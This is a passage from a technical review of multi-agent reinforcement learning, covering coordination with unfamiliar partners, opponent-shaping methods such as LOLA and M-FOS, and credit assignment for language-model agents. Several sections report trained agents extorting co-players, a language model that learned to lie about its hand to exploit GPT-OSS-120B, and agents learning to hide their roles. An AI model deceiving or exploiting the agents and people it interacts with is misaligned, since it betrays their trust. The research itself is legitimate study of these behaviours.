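Varying the training partners' skill mattered most. When tested with an agent that imitated human players, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 10.6 deliveries per episode, compared with 4.7 when it had trained only with fully trained partners. When the test partner was untrained, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Also varying the training partners' network designs did not improve on the full method. Much of the benefit may have come from seeing more states during training, since Gessler and colleagues later identified unfamiliar states as a major cause of failure in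 this game. A clumsy partner leaves pots half full and stands in doorways, so the agent sees situations that two experts would never create.

In a study with 114 people, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play delivered the most dishes on average, and participants preferred them to the three main alternatives. They used no human data in training, yet did better than an alternative that had trained with a model of human play. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games could need an unrealistically large number of training partners.

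### One partner in many environments

Jha and colleagues varied the environment and kept a single self-play partner. Let S(π, π′, m) be the score of two policies in environment m. Population methods such as Fictitious Co-Play keep m fixed and maximise the average of S(πᵢ, π, m) over many partners πᵢ. Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) maximises

the average over m of S(π, π, m).

A habit such as "always walk clockwise" is useful in one kitchen but may be impossible in another, so an agent that has to cope with billions of kitchens may do better by watching its partner.

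The first test of this used the dual-destination game, in which two agents start on opposite sides of a small open grid and must stand on different green squares. Each step subtracts 1 point, and each step on which both agents are in place adds 3. In the fixed version, each agent is equally far from both squares, so there are two equally good solutions. An oracle that always responds correctly to its partner walks for three steps, then earns a net 2 points on each of the remaining 97, for a total of 191 out of a possible 200, or 0.955.

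CEC trained on random positions that excluded the fixed layout. Paired with partners from other runs on that layout, it scored 0.931, compared with the oracle's 0.955. Ordinary self-play agents failed with unfamiliar partners even though they had trained on the fixed layout. Fictitious Co-Play did better than ordinary self-play on the fixed layout but failed when the squares or starting positions moved. CEC scored 0.966 on 100 new layouts.

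The result weakened when the game had more solutions. With a second pair of coloured squares that also earned the reward, CEC scored 0.404 on the fixed layout, less than half its earlier score but still ahead of Fictitious Co-Play at 0.251 and self-play at 0.083. Without a recurrent network to give it memory, CEC never earned a positive reward in training, which suggests that it works by adjusting to a partner during the episode.

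For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places onions, plates, pots and delivery points at random, and checks that the agents can reach what they need. It rotates about half the kitchens and rejects any whose objects match one of the standard five. The standard five serve as a test, but they are not entirely new to CEC, because it trained on the same walls many times.

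When all agents were paired with partners from other training runs, CEC still beat those that had trained in the standard kitchens, including agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play and E3T. E3T adds random actions to a self-play partner and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do. In 100 other generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T earned no reward. Training CEC for another 100 million steps in one standard kitchen improved its score there but lowered it in the generated kitchens.

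Eighty people then played with the agents, half in each of two standard kitchens. E3T, which had trained in the test kitchen, earned the highest score, and CEC scored significantly more than Fictitious Co-Play. People rated CEC higher on adapting to them, consistency, enjoyment and coordination, and found it the least frustrating. It also collided with them least often.

Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC loses points because it gives way to people and goes along with their poor strategies. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. E3T's training in the same kitchen could also explain the gap. E3T was the better partner for delivering soup, but the ratings may matter more if people have to work with the agent every day.

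### Varying partners and environments together

Jha and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's random partner to CEC. The combination scored 28.21 in the five standard kitchens, compared with 130.51 for CEC alone, and earned about half as much reward as CEC during training. They attribute the drop to the extra noise and suspect that the combination needs larger networks and more training.

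Zhang, Liang and colleagues successfully combined varied partners with varied environments in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026). Their method, Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP), first trains six partners by self-play across generated environments and saves early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then trains with these 18 frozen partners across the same range of environments. It must also predict the next state, which depends partly on what its partner does. Removing this prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

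In a foraging game where two agents must choose the same one of two goals to stand on, CEC handled new goal positions well but earned only about half as much as CECP when the partner was also new. Separate training runs had still formed conflicting conventions despite the varied environments. A rule such as "go to the upper goal" works on almost every map, so changing the map does little to discourage it.

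CECP also had the best average results in Overcooked, both with partners from other runs and with 73 human players, who rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the alternatives. The comparison included CEC and Fictitious Co-Play but not E3T, which had outscored CEC with people. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that adding varied partners can improve on CEC, but not that CECP is the best partner for people in a kitchen known in advance.

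The agent seemed to recognise different partners. A simple classifier could predict a partner's training stage from the agent's memory with better-than-chance accuracy, which rose during the episode. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot when it had a skilled partner, who could be expected to finish that soup. With a less skilled partner, it went to a pot that needed only one more onion.

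### Sharing attention

Another way to help agents coordinate when they haven't trained together is to give them a signal that needs no prior agreement. People often look at the object they intend to use, and others follow their gaze. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method called MATE. Each agent's network produces a map of its attention, which its partner receives at the next step. Training rewards an agent for attending to objects that its partner is about to attend to, and Other-Play's relabelling prevents fixed conventions.

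In the card game, two agents have seven steps to prepare and must then privately choose the same card out of five, which they would do 20% of the time by chance. Agents trained with Other-Play stayed at chance because they had no information about their partner. MATE agents matched 87.2% of the time with their own partners and 82.3% with partners from other runs (cross-play). Removing the relabelling, the shared map or the link to objects brought cross-play back to chance. Removing the link to objects is the most informative of these tests, because the agents still had a channel but partners from other runs could not interpret what came through it.

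MATE's score also dropped less with new partners in a foraging game, from 0.460 in self-play to 0.446 in cross-play, while ordinary independent PPO fell from 0.356 to 0.229. In the simple demo cook layout of OvercookedV2, MATE scored 132.2 in cross-play, compared with 116.8 for Other-Play and 125.3 for a method that rewards randomness, though its lead over the latter is within the margin of error. Most of the progress on this layout came from a simpler change. Gessler and colleagues' version of Other-Play had scored 47. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the increase to 116.8 to centring each agent's view on itself, which removed conventions tied to fixed positions.

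The main limitation is that a partner has to supply an attention map. Two MATE agents can do this, but an agent of another design may not have one, and a person would need something like an eye tracker. Benintendi and colleagues tested only AI partners. Training also requires a program that identifies the relevant objects.

### What variety costs and how to measure it

Fictitious Co-Play must train a new set of partners for every task. CEC trains one policy for 3 billion steps, which takes about five hours at the generator's top speed of 10 million steps per minute on one graphics processor. CECP uses 3 billion steps per agent, so its six partners and one final agent need 21 billion, seven times as many as CEC. Some of CECP's advantage could come from this additional training, since CEC's scores were still rising when Jha and colleagues stopped for reasons of time and cost. The extra training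 may also be unnecessary in some games, such as LeRoy and Kolb's drone game, where independent PPO agents coped well with a new teammate.

Counting partners is a poor measure of variety, because 32 agents might all behave alike. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the actions that agents would choose in the same states, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For N policies, it is

H(average policy) − average of H(πᵢ),

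where H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the action is. The result is zero if all the policies are the same. It is large if each agent is predictable but they choose different actions. They calculated it for eight partners from each method in the standard kitchens, along with the value for the most similar pair. MEP and CoMeDi are methods that explicitly encourage diversity.

| Partners trained for | Whole population | Most similar pair |
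|---|---|---|
| CECP | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| MEP | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |

CECP's partners were the least diverse by the first measure, yet its final agent did best. The measure covers only differences within the five kitchens, not the variety that comes from training in many others. It also counts differences that don't matter, such as whether a partner walks up and then left or left and then up, even if both need the same response. Two partners that differ only in which pot they fill may score as nearly identical but require different responses. A more useful measure would be how much an agent loses by treating one partner as if it were the other.

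### Partners that go on learning

The partners in Fictitious Co-Play and CECP are saved snapshots of learning agents, and they do not learn while the new agent trains with them. This training can still prepare the agent for a partner that changes slowly. If the partner improves between episodes and always resembles one of the snapshots, the agent can identify it again in each episode.

This training can fail when the partner also adapts to the agent. Agents trained with partners that never change can learn to guess once and then copy their partner. Two such agents can get stuck, like Alice and Bob when both swap codes after every failure, because neither has learned when to keep its own action. If their first guesses differ, they swap actions for the rest of the game and never match. They average 5 out of 10 together, compared with 9.5 when each plays with a partner that never changes.

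In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium policy would be safe against a learning opponent, because its guarantee holds whatever the opponent does. The agents that researchers can train in practice do not have this guarantee. *VGC-Bench*'s fictitious play agent won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one, but strong players learned to beat it after enough games. The cooperative studies gave people little time to learn. In Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, participants played one game of 200 steps with each method.

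An agent can also train against opponents that learn. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) trains a rule for updating a policy, so the agent keeps changing after training ends. Its training opponents include simple learners, copies of itself, fixed strategies and exploiters. The exploiters see the agent's current policy and choose their own after it has updated. New exploiters are added over six rounds, much as PSRO adds new policies to its set. The opponents therefore vary in how they learn as well as how they play, but the designer still has to choose which kinds of learner to include.

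## Can an agent predict or influence how its co-players learn?

An agent that trains with frozen partners never has to consider what a partner will learn next, or how its own behaviour affects that learning. Other methods model how co-players change. The simplest infer a co-player's current policy from its behaviour, some train an agent to adapt quickly, and the most ambitious are designed to influence what the co-player learns.

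### Inferring a co-player's policy

An agent can keep a list of policies that its co-player might be following and give each one a probability. In the matching game, suppose the list has two entries, a partner that plays A 90% of the time and one that plays A 40% of the time, and the agent starts by considering them equally likely. If the partner plays B, the second entry becomes 86% likely, because 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) is about 0.86. After two Bs in a row, it is 97% likely, and the agent can switch to B immediately. The Q-learner in the earlier example needed about 180 steps to learn that B had become the better choice.

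The method is this fast only because the list contains the right policies. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) calls the method type-based reasoning and surveys it with two others. Plan recognition infers a co-player's goal, and recursive reasoning also models what the co-player thinks about the agent. In some settings, such as robot soccer, an agent cannot see its co-players' actions directly and has to infer them.

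Confidence can also make the agent slow to notice a change. If the partner plays A in 18 of the first 20 rounds, the odds in favour of the 90% policy reach about 60,000 to 1. If the partner then drifts to playing A 40% of the time, the agent needs about 15 more rounds, on average, to favour the 40% policy. If the agent instead assumes a 1% chance that the partner switches policy in each round, the odds stay below 99 to 1 before each new observation, and three Bs in a row are enough to reverse them.

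### Training an agent to adapt

Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, used meta-learning, which trains an agent to perform well after a short period of adaptation. They treated a learning opponent as a sequence of tasks, one for each version of its policy. Let Jᵢ be the agent's expected return against version i. The agent starts from parameters θ and adapts using its experience with version i, and training chooses θ and the step size α so that the result does well against version i + 1:

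maximise Jᵢ₊₁(φ), where φ = θ + α∇Jᵢ(θ).

The formula shows one gradient step, but the agents took three. They competed in RoboSumo, where two simulated multi-legged robots try to push each other out of a ring. After every three episodes, the opponent switched to a later version of its policy. In most cases, the meta-learning agents improved their win rates within about 100 episodes, while the other agents often got worse.

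This advantage depended on having little data. With more than 50 episodes per version, an agent that kept training with PPO could also compete with the opponent. The meta-learning agents barely benefited from the additional experience because they were limited to three gradient steps from the same starting point. The opponent's versions in this test came from an earlier training run, so the agent's behaviour could not affect how the opponent changed.

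### Looking ahead to the co-player's next update

An ordinary policy gradient learner computes its gradient as if its co-player's policy were fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, a method in which the agent instead accounts for how its own policy affects the co-player's next update. This began the line of research called opponent shaping.

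Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. LOLA tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), the agent's return after the co-player has taken a learning step Δθ₂. If the step is small,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁,

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. LOLA assumes that the co-player follows its own gradient with step size η, so Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. This step depends on θ₁, because the agent's policy affects what the co-player gains by changing. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∇₂V₁ as fixed, gives the update

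θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ is the agent's own step size. The first part is ordinary gradient ascent. The last part is the shaping term, which multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the co-player by how much the agent can influence that change.

In the earlier xy game, the shaping term is −ηx for the first player and −ηy for the second. With both step sizes at 0.1, the updates become

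x ← x + 0.1(y − 0.1x) and y ← y + 0.1(−x − 0.1y).

Each step now multiplies x² + y² by 0.9901, whereas ordinary learning multiplied it by 1.01. The players therefore spiral inward instead of outward, getting about half a percent closer to the origin with each step.

### Why looking ahead can favour reciprocity

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each player therefore does better by defecting in a single round, but in the iterated version they play repeatedly and can respond to earlier moves.

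Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p if its co-player has just cooperated and with probability q if it has just defected. The co-player ignores the past and cooperates with probability c. Agent 1 then cooperates in a fraction q + (p − q)c of rounds, and the average rewards per round are

V₁ = −2 − [q + (p − q)c] + 2c and V₂ = −2 − c + 2[q + (p − q)c].

Ordinary gradient ascent lowers both p and q, because cooperating reduces agent 1's reward and agent 1 treats c as fixed. But the slope of the co-player's reward in c is 2(p − q) − 1, so the co-player learns to cooperate if p exceeds q by more than one half. LOLA accounts for this with a shaping term that adds 2η(2 − p + q) to the slope for p and subtracts the same amount from the slope for q. If all three probabilities start at 0.5 and η is 1, the slope for p changes from −0.5 to 3.5 and the slope for q from −0.5 to −4.5. Agent 1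 therefore learns, out of self-interest, to reward cooperation and punish defection.

The result depends on η, the step size LOLA assumes for the co-player's learning. At p = 1, q = 0 and c = 1, the slope for p is −1 + 2η, so if η is below 0.5, agent 1 starts cooperating less even though its co-player always cooperates.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with policies that remember one round. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged a reward of −1.98 per round, close to what constant defection would give, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly played tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the co-player's last move. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA agents, unlike ordinary learners, settled near the equilibrium.

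LOLA requires an agent to know its co-player's learning rule, rewards and policy parameters, and the agent looks only one update ahead. The shaping term also requires second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from sampled games. An agent can estimate the policy parameters from observed actions, but this worked less well in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters chose coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to estimate them.

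LOLA also assumes that the co-player is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. COLA modifies LOLA to try to make the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent. Stable opponent shaping, as *LOQA* (2024) describes it, blends LOLA with a more stable form of looking ahead. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reduces LOLA's sensitivity to how the parameters represent a policy.

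### Treating a co-player's learning as a longer game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS; Lu, Willi et al., 2022) treats the co-player's whole learning process as a longer game, in which each move is a complete episode of the original game. The M-FOS agent chooses a policy for each episode and receives the episode's return as its reward, and then the co-player updates. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total return over many updates. It doesn't need to know the co-player's learning rule or calculate second derivatives.

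The table gives the average reward per round in the prisoner's dilemma over 100 updates.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner and ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

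M-FOS exploits the ordinary learner with a form of extortion, in which an agent makes cooperation worthwhile for its co-player but keeps most of the benefit. In the earlier example, suppose agent 1 sets p to 0.6 and q to 0. The co-player gets −1.8 if it always cooperates and −2 if it always defects, so it learns to cooperate, and agent 1 gets −0.6. M-FOS goes further by alternating between an extortionate policy and defection. The learner adapts too slowly and ends up with less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

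The win over LOLA is less robust. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both PPO and a genetic algorithm and reported the better result. The genetic algorithm produced the −0.73, while the PPO version scored −1.03 against LOLA's −1.02.

Shaping also lengthens the horizon, because the benefit comes only after the co-player has updated. In Lu and colleagues' version of the Coin Game, an episode lasts 16 steps, but the shaper learns from rewards across 16 episodes. Its first action can therefore affect rewards up to 255 steps later, instead of 15. The earlier difficulties with distant, noisy rewards apply over this longer span. But the 16-episode game is stationary as long as the co-player keeps the same learning rule, even though its policy keeps changing. If the co-player is also learning to shape, the 16-episode game is non-stationary too.

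### When two shapers meet

Two agents that each try to shape the other's learning can do very badly together. In the game of Chicken, each player either swerves or goes straight, and both lose 100 if neither swerves. LOLA learns to go straight because this makes most learners swerve, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96. When LOLA played M-FOS, the agent that committed first had the advantage. M-FOS did worse than LOLA when it had to start from a random policy, because LOLA had already committed to going straight after one update. When M-FOS could choose its first policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

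Lu and colleagues avoided mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma by training M-FOS mainly with ordinary learners at first, then gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS often exploits its co-players if it trains only with ordinary learners, and learns to reciprocate if it trains with another M-FOS agent.

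*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) explains how extortion can turn into cooperation. Suppose two agents each cooperate 60% of the time after the other cooperates and never after the other defects. If one of them cooperates one more time, it loses 1 unit of reward now but raises the other's chance of cooperating in the next round by 0.6, for an expected gain of 1.2. Each agent therefore has a reason to cooperate more, as long as it doesn't discount the next round too heavily.

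In their experiments, shapers learned to extort ordinary learners, and two shapers that had learned to extort became cooperative when they then trained together. A mixed group of shapers and ordinary learners also learned to cooperate. A group of only shapers remained in mutual defection because none of them could observe how an ordinary learner responds to being shaped.

The same analysis explains why LOLA cooperates when it looks only a few updates ahead. Over so few updates, the co-player it imagines still resembles the real one, which is itself trying to extort. When LOLA looked many updates ahead, the agents tried to extort each other and both earned little, less than with the shorter look-ahead.

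### Giving credit for influencing an update

Shaping is hard to learn by trial and error partly because co-players usually update from a batch of many games. Suppose a co-player learns from 100 games played in parallel, and the shaper cooperates once in one of them, which lowers its reward by 1. This changes the co-player's next policy only slightly, raising the shaper's later reward by 0.02 in each game. The shaper's total reward over all 100 games rises by 1, but a shaper that counts only the game in which it cooperated records a loss of 0.98.

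Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware policy gradient, COALA-PG, corrects this. It credits an action with the rewards that follow it in the same episode of its own game, plus the rewards from later episodes in all the parallel games. They prove that this gives the correct gradient on average, without second derivatives or access to the co-player's parameters. Their method uses a single policy with a memory that spans several episodes, as does the simplified version of M-FOS in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023).

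Agents with the same kind of network ended up defecting when trained in a mixed group with M-FOS's update rule, while those trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other. The COALA-PG agents also cooperated in a simplified clean-up game, where apples grow faster if someone cleans a river. They shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with the other methods and less often used a beam that temporarily freezes the other player. When paired with ordinary learners, they left most of the cleaning to the other player.

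### Cooperation from ordinary training

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents learned to cooperate without any special shaping method. The agents trained on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, using a recurrent network with memory of the whole game. Each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with fixed players. Each fixed player had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of co-player they had, so they had to work it out from its moves.

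The researchers trained agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy gradient method, and with predictive policy improvement. The second method trains a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a game, starting with 200,000 games between random fixed players. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and raises the probability of actions with better predicted results. It then retrains the network on the new games.

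With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect instead when the fixed players were removed from training. They also learned to defect when each agent was told at the start of a game whether its co-player was a learning agent and, if not, which fixed policy it had, so that it no longer had to infer this from the co-player's behaviour.

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in three stages, using predictive policy improvement:

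1. They trained an agent only with the fixed players. It learned to identify a player's policy during a game and move towards the best response.
2. They froze this agent's network and trained a new agent against it. Although its weights no longer changed, the frozen agent still adapted within each game, and the new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two such extorting agents together. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more, first within games and then, as their weights changed, from one game to the next.

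Training with the whole mixture combines these stages. An agent adapts within a game through its memory, much like an ordinary learner. Its weights change more slowly between games, which lets it learn to shape others. The variety of partners makes agents responsive, which allows their co-players to shape them.

The three stages support this explanation well for predictive policy improvement, but less well for A2C. In the third stage, the A2C agents initially moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The test without fixed players is also harder to interpret for predictive policy improvement, because the researchers changed the network's initial training data at the same time. All the experiments used small networks in a single two-player game, so they do not show whether larger groups would cooperate.

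### Reweighting advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to a change in the advantage that a policy gradient uses. They assume that a co-player tries to maximise its return and chooses actions with higher expected returns more often. If A¹ₜ and A²ₜ are the two agents' advantages at step t, agent 1 replaces its own with

A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ, summed over earlier steps k < t,

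where β sets the strength of shaping. The sum measures how well the game has gone for agent 1 so far. If it has gone well, agent 1 becomes more likely to take actions that help its co-player. If it has gone badly, agent 1 becomes more likely to take actions that hurt its co-player.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and an advantage of 2 for the co-player, and βγ is 0.5. If the sum is 2, the new advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, so the update makes cooperation more likely. If the sum is −2, the new advantage is −3. This resembles tit-for-tat, which the agents learned in the prisoner's dilemma. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the version for larger groups that adds up the extra term over all co-players.

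Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form under certain conditions. Their version needs no second derivatives and works with PPO, but during training it must estimate the co-player's advantages, which requires information about the co-player's rewards. They also prove that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, which they present as a strength. However, constant mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the method does not push agents that already always defect towards cooperation.

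A different approach is to shape what a co-player believes. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) applies this to games with hidden roles. If a spy would take some action 60% of the time and an ally 20% of the time, an observer who thought both roles equally likely should believe, after seeing the action, that there is a 75% chance the agent is a spy. The agent looks several such belief updates ahead and learns to reveal or hide its role, depending on which earns more reward. It outperformed PPO and an earlier method that rewards deception. The approach requires a good model of how observers update their beliefs, and errors in that model can build up over several steps.

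### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted M-FOS to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, and each move was a single token. In each trial, they played five episodes of 20 rounds in five parallel games. The ordinary learner updated after every episode, while the shaper updated only at the end of the trial. The shaper's prompt contained the last round and a count of each outcome so far.

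After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives the average reward per round.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, changed rewards | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

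The shaper exploited its co-player almost completely in the first two games. The co-player was far from playing a best response, since it could have earned at least 1 in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and 0 on average in matching pennies by tossing a coin. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of past outcomes did not have the same effect, so extra information alone does not explain the shaper's advantage.

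In the stag hunt, players do best if both hunt the stag, but hunting hare is safer. Most pairs of ordinary learners ended up hunting hare, while the shaper led its co-player to hunt the stag, and both benefited. In the last game, both players cooperated, but only after the researchers changed the shaper's rewards to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. The same technique can exploit a co-player or help it, depending on which benefits the shaper more.

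Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models greedy in all three of their games. They used Advantage Alignment to train a model that would cooperate without being easy to exploit. They chose this method partly because the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. The model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, trained with current and past copies of itself.

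In one game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each draws a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the winner values each coin at 10 while the loser values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. They do best over many rounds if they report their hands honestly and let the winner take all the coins. The researchers also trained "cooperators" to maximise the two players' combined reward.

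| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents earned somewhat less reward than the cooperators but lost much less to greedy players. They also exploited cooperators to some extent.

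Piche and colleagues then froze an agent and trained a new one against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The new agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, sometimes by falsely stating that its own hand had won. It learned to cooperate with the Advantage Alignment agents because greedy play no longer increased its reward. This is stronger evidence than a test with fixed opponents, although only one side was learning.

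Training was unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three runs with the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text. The games had only two players, and during training each agent's updates used the other's rewards, which a competitor would have little reason to share.

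## Do agents built on language models face the same problems?

A language model starts reinforcement learning with broad knowledge from its training text, so it rarely has to begin with random moves. It can tell a partner what it plans to do. It can also adapt within a conversation, because its input includes everything said so far.

These abilities help, but both original problems remain. The model often gets a single reward after a long series of decisions, and its induced environment keeps changing if its co-players are also learning. ShapeLLM showed that a language model can even shape what a co-player learns.

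### One reward for a hundred thousand tokens

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. A model may write 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to solve a hard mathematics problem. Agents that browse the web or fix software often take 10 to 100 turns, and in one software benchmark they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The only reward usually comes at the end.

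A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage, which is called episode-level credit. Step-level credit is instead based on comparing what followed from the same point in different attempts.

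Suppose an agent has to fix a bug by opening the right file and then making the right change. It makes four attempts, and one succeeds. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The table leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Reward | Episode credit, both steps | Step credit, opening the file | Step credit, making the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
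| Right file, right change | 1 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| Right file, wrong change | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Wrong file | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong file | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

In the second attempt, the agent opened the right file, but episode credit makes that step less likely in future. Step credit assigns more of the blame to the wrong change, because the first attempt succeeded from the same point. But opening the right file still gets −0.25, because this kind of step credit uses only what happened next in the same attempt.

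The error shrinks with more attempts. Opening the right file gets +0.75 once and −0.25 once, an average of +0.25, while opening the wrong file averages −0.25. The penalty for opening the right file is therefore noise around a correct average, but long episodes contain many such steps and each attempt takes a lot of compute.

A second agent makes this harder. If one agent opens the right file and another makes the wrong change, the first still gets −0.25. The value of the first agent's step also depends on its partner's skill. Opening the right file is worth 0.5 when the partner makes the right change half the time, and 0.9 once the partner has learned to make it 90% of the time.

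### Mixing the two kinds of credit

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, a method that chooses a different mixture of episode and step credit for each response. It first measures how surprising a response was, using the average negative log-probability of its tokens. Dividing this by the average for the whole episode gives a score c, and the final advantage is

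A = (1 − λ) × (episode credit) + λ × (step credit), where λ = min{0.5 + 0.25c, 1}.

The reasoning is that a surprising response often marks a point where the agent had real alternatives, so local comparisons matter more there. In the bug example, a wrong change with average surprise (c = 1) gets −0.44, and one twice as surprising gets −0.50. The correct first step gets −0.25 however the two kinds of credit are mixed, because both give it the same value.

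The researchers tested GACA on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Episode only | 85.94% |
| Step only | 84.60% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.05% |
| GACA with scores shuffled within each episode | 88.54% |
| GACA | 96.88% |

Combining the two kinds of credit clearly helped. The evidence for adapting the mixture is weaker, because adapting it solved about 5 more tasks out of 128 than the best fixed mixture, and GACA's result comes from a single training run, at the checkpoint that scored highest in validation. The comparison with other methods is weaker still, because their scores come from other papers. GRPO's published score is 72.8%, but the episode-only version here reached 85.94% with much the same kind of credit, so much of GACA's lead over GRPO probably comes from differences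 in training.

### Finding out what a step really contributed

One direct way to test a step is to return to the state before it, try something else and compare the results. Zhang points out that feeding the same text back to the model does not restore a website or database to its earlier state. When several agents are learning, a fair comparison must also keep the other agents' policies the same.

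Logs alone can be misleading. In a version of Zhang's example, an agent presses button 1 or button 2, depending on a condition that the log leaves out, and always succeeds. The logs would be the same whether button 1 always works and button 2 works only half the time, or the reverse, so no method could tell from them which button is better.

Credit across agents has received much less attention. Of the 56 papers in the survey that propose a core credit assignment method, only four cover multi-agent systems. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) expresses this credit in words. One language model reads the whole episode and explains how each agent affected the result, and other models use these explanations to revise each agent's written instructions. The agents' weights stay the same, but their policies change whenever their instructions do, so they can still be moving targets for each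 other.

LangMARL scored 184.4 in the Overcooked kitchen Coordination Ring, compared with 163.8 for the best alternative, and 22.9 compared with 14.3 in a game where 20 pistons must move a ball together. These gains show the explanations were useful, but a plausible explanation can still credit the wrong agent. Zhang treats such judgements as indirect evidence unless researchers check them by changing the step and observing the result.

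### One learner, a learning team or self-play

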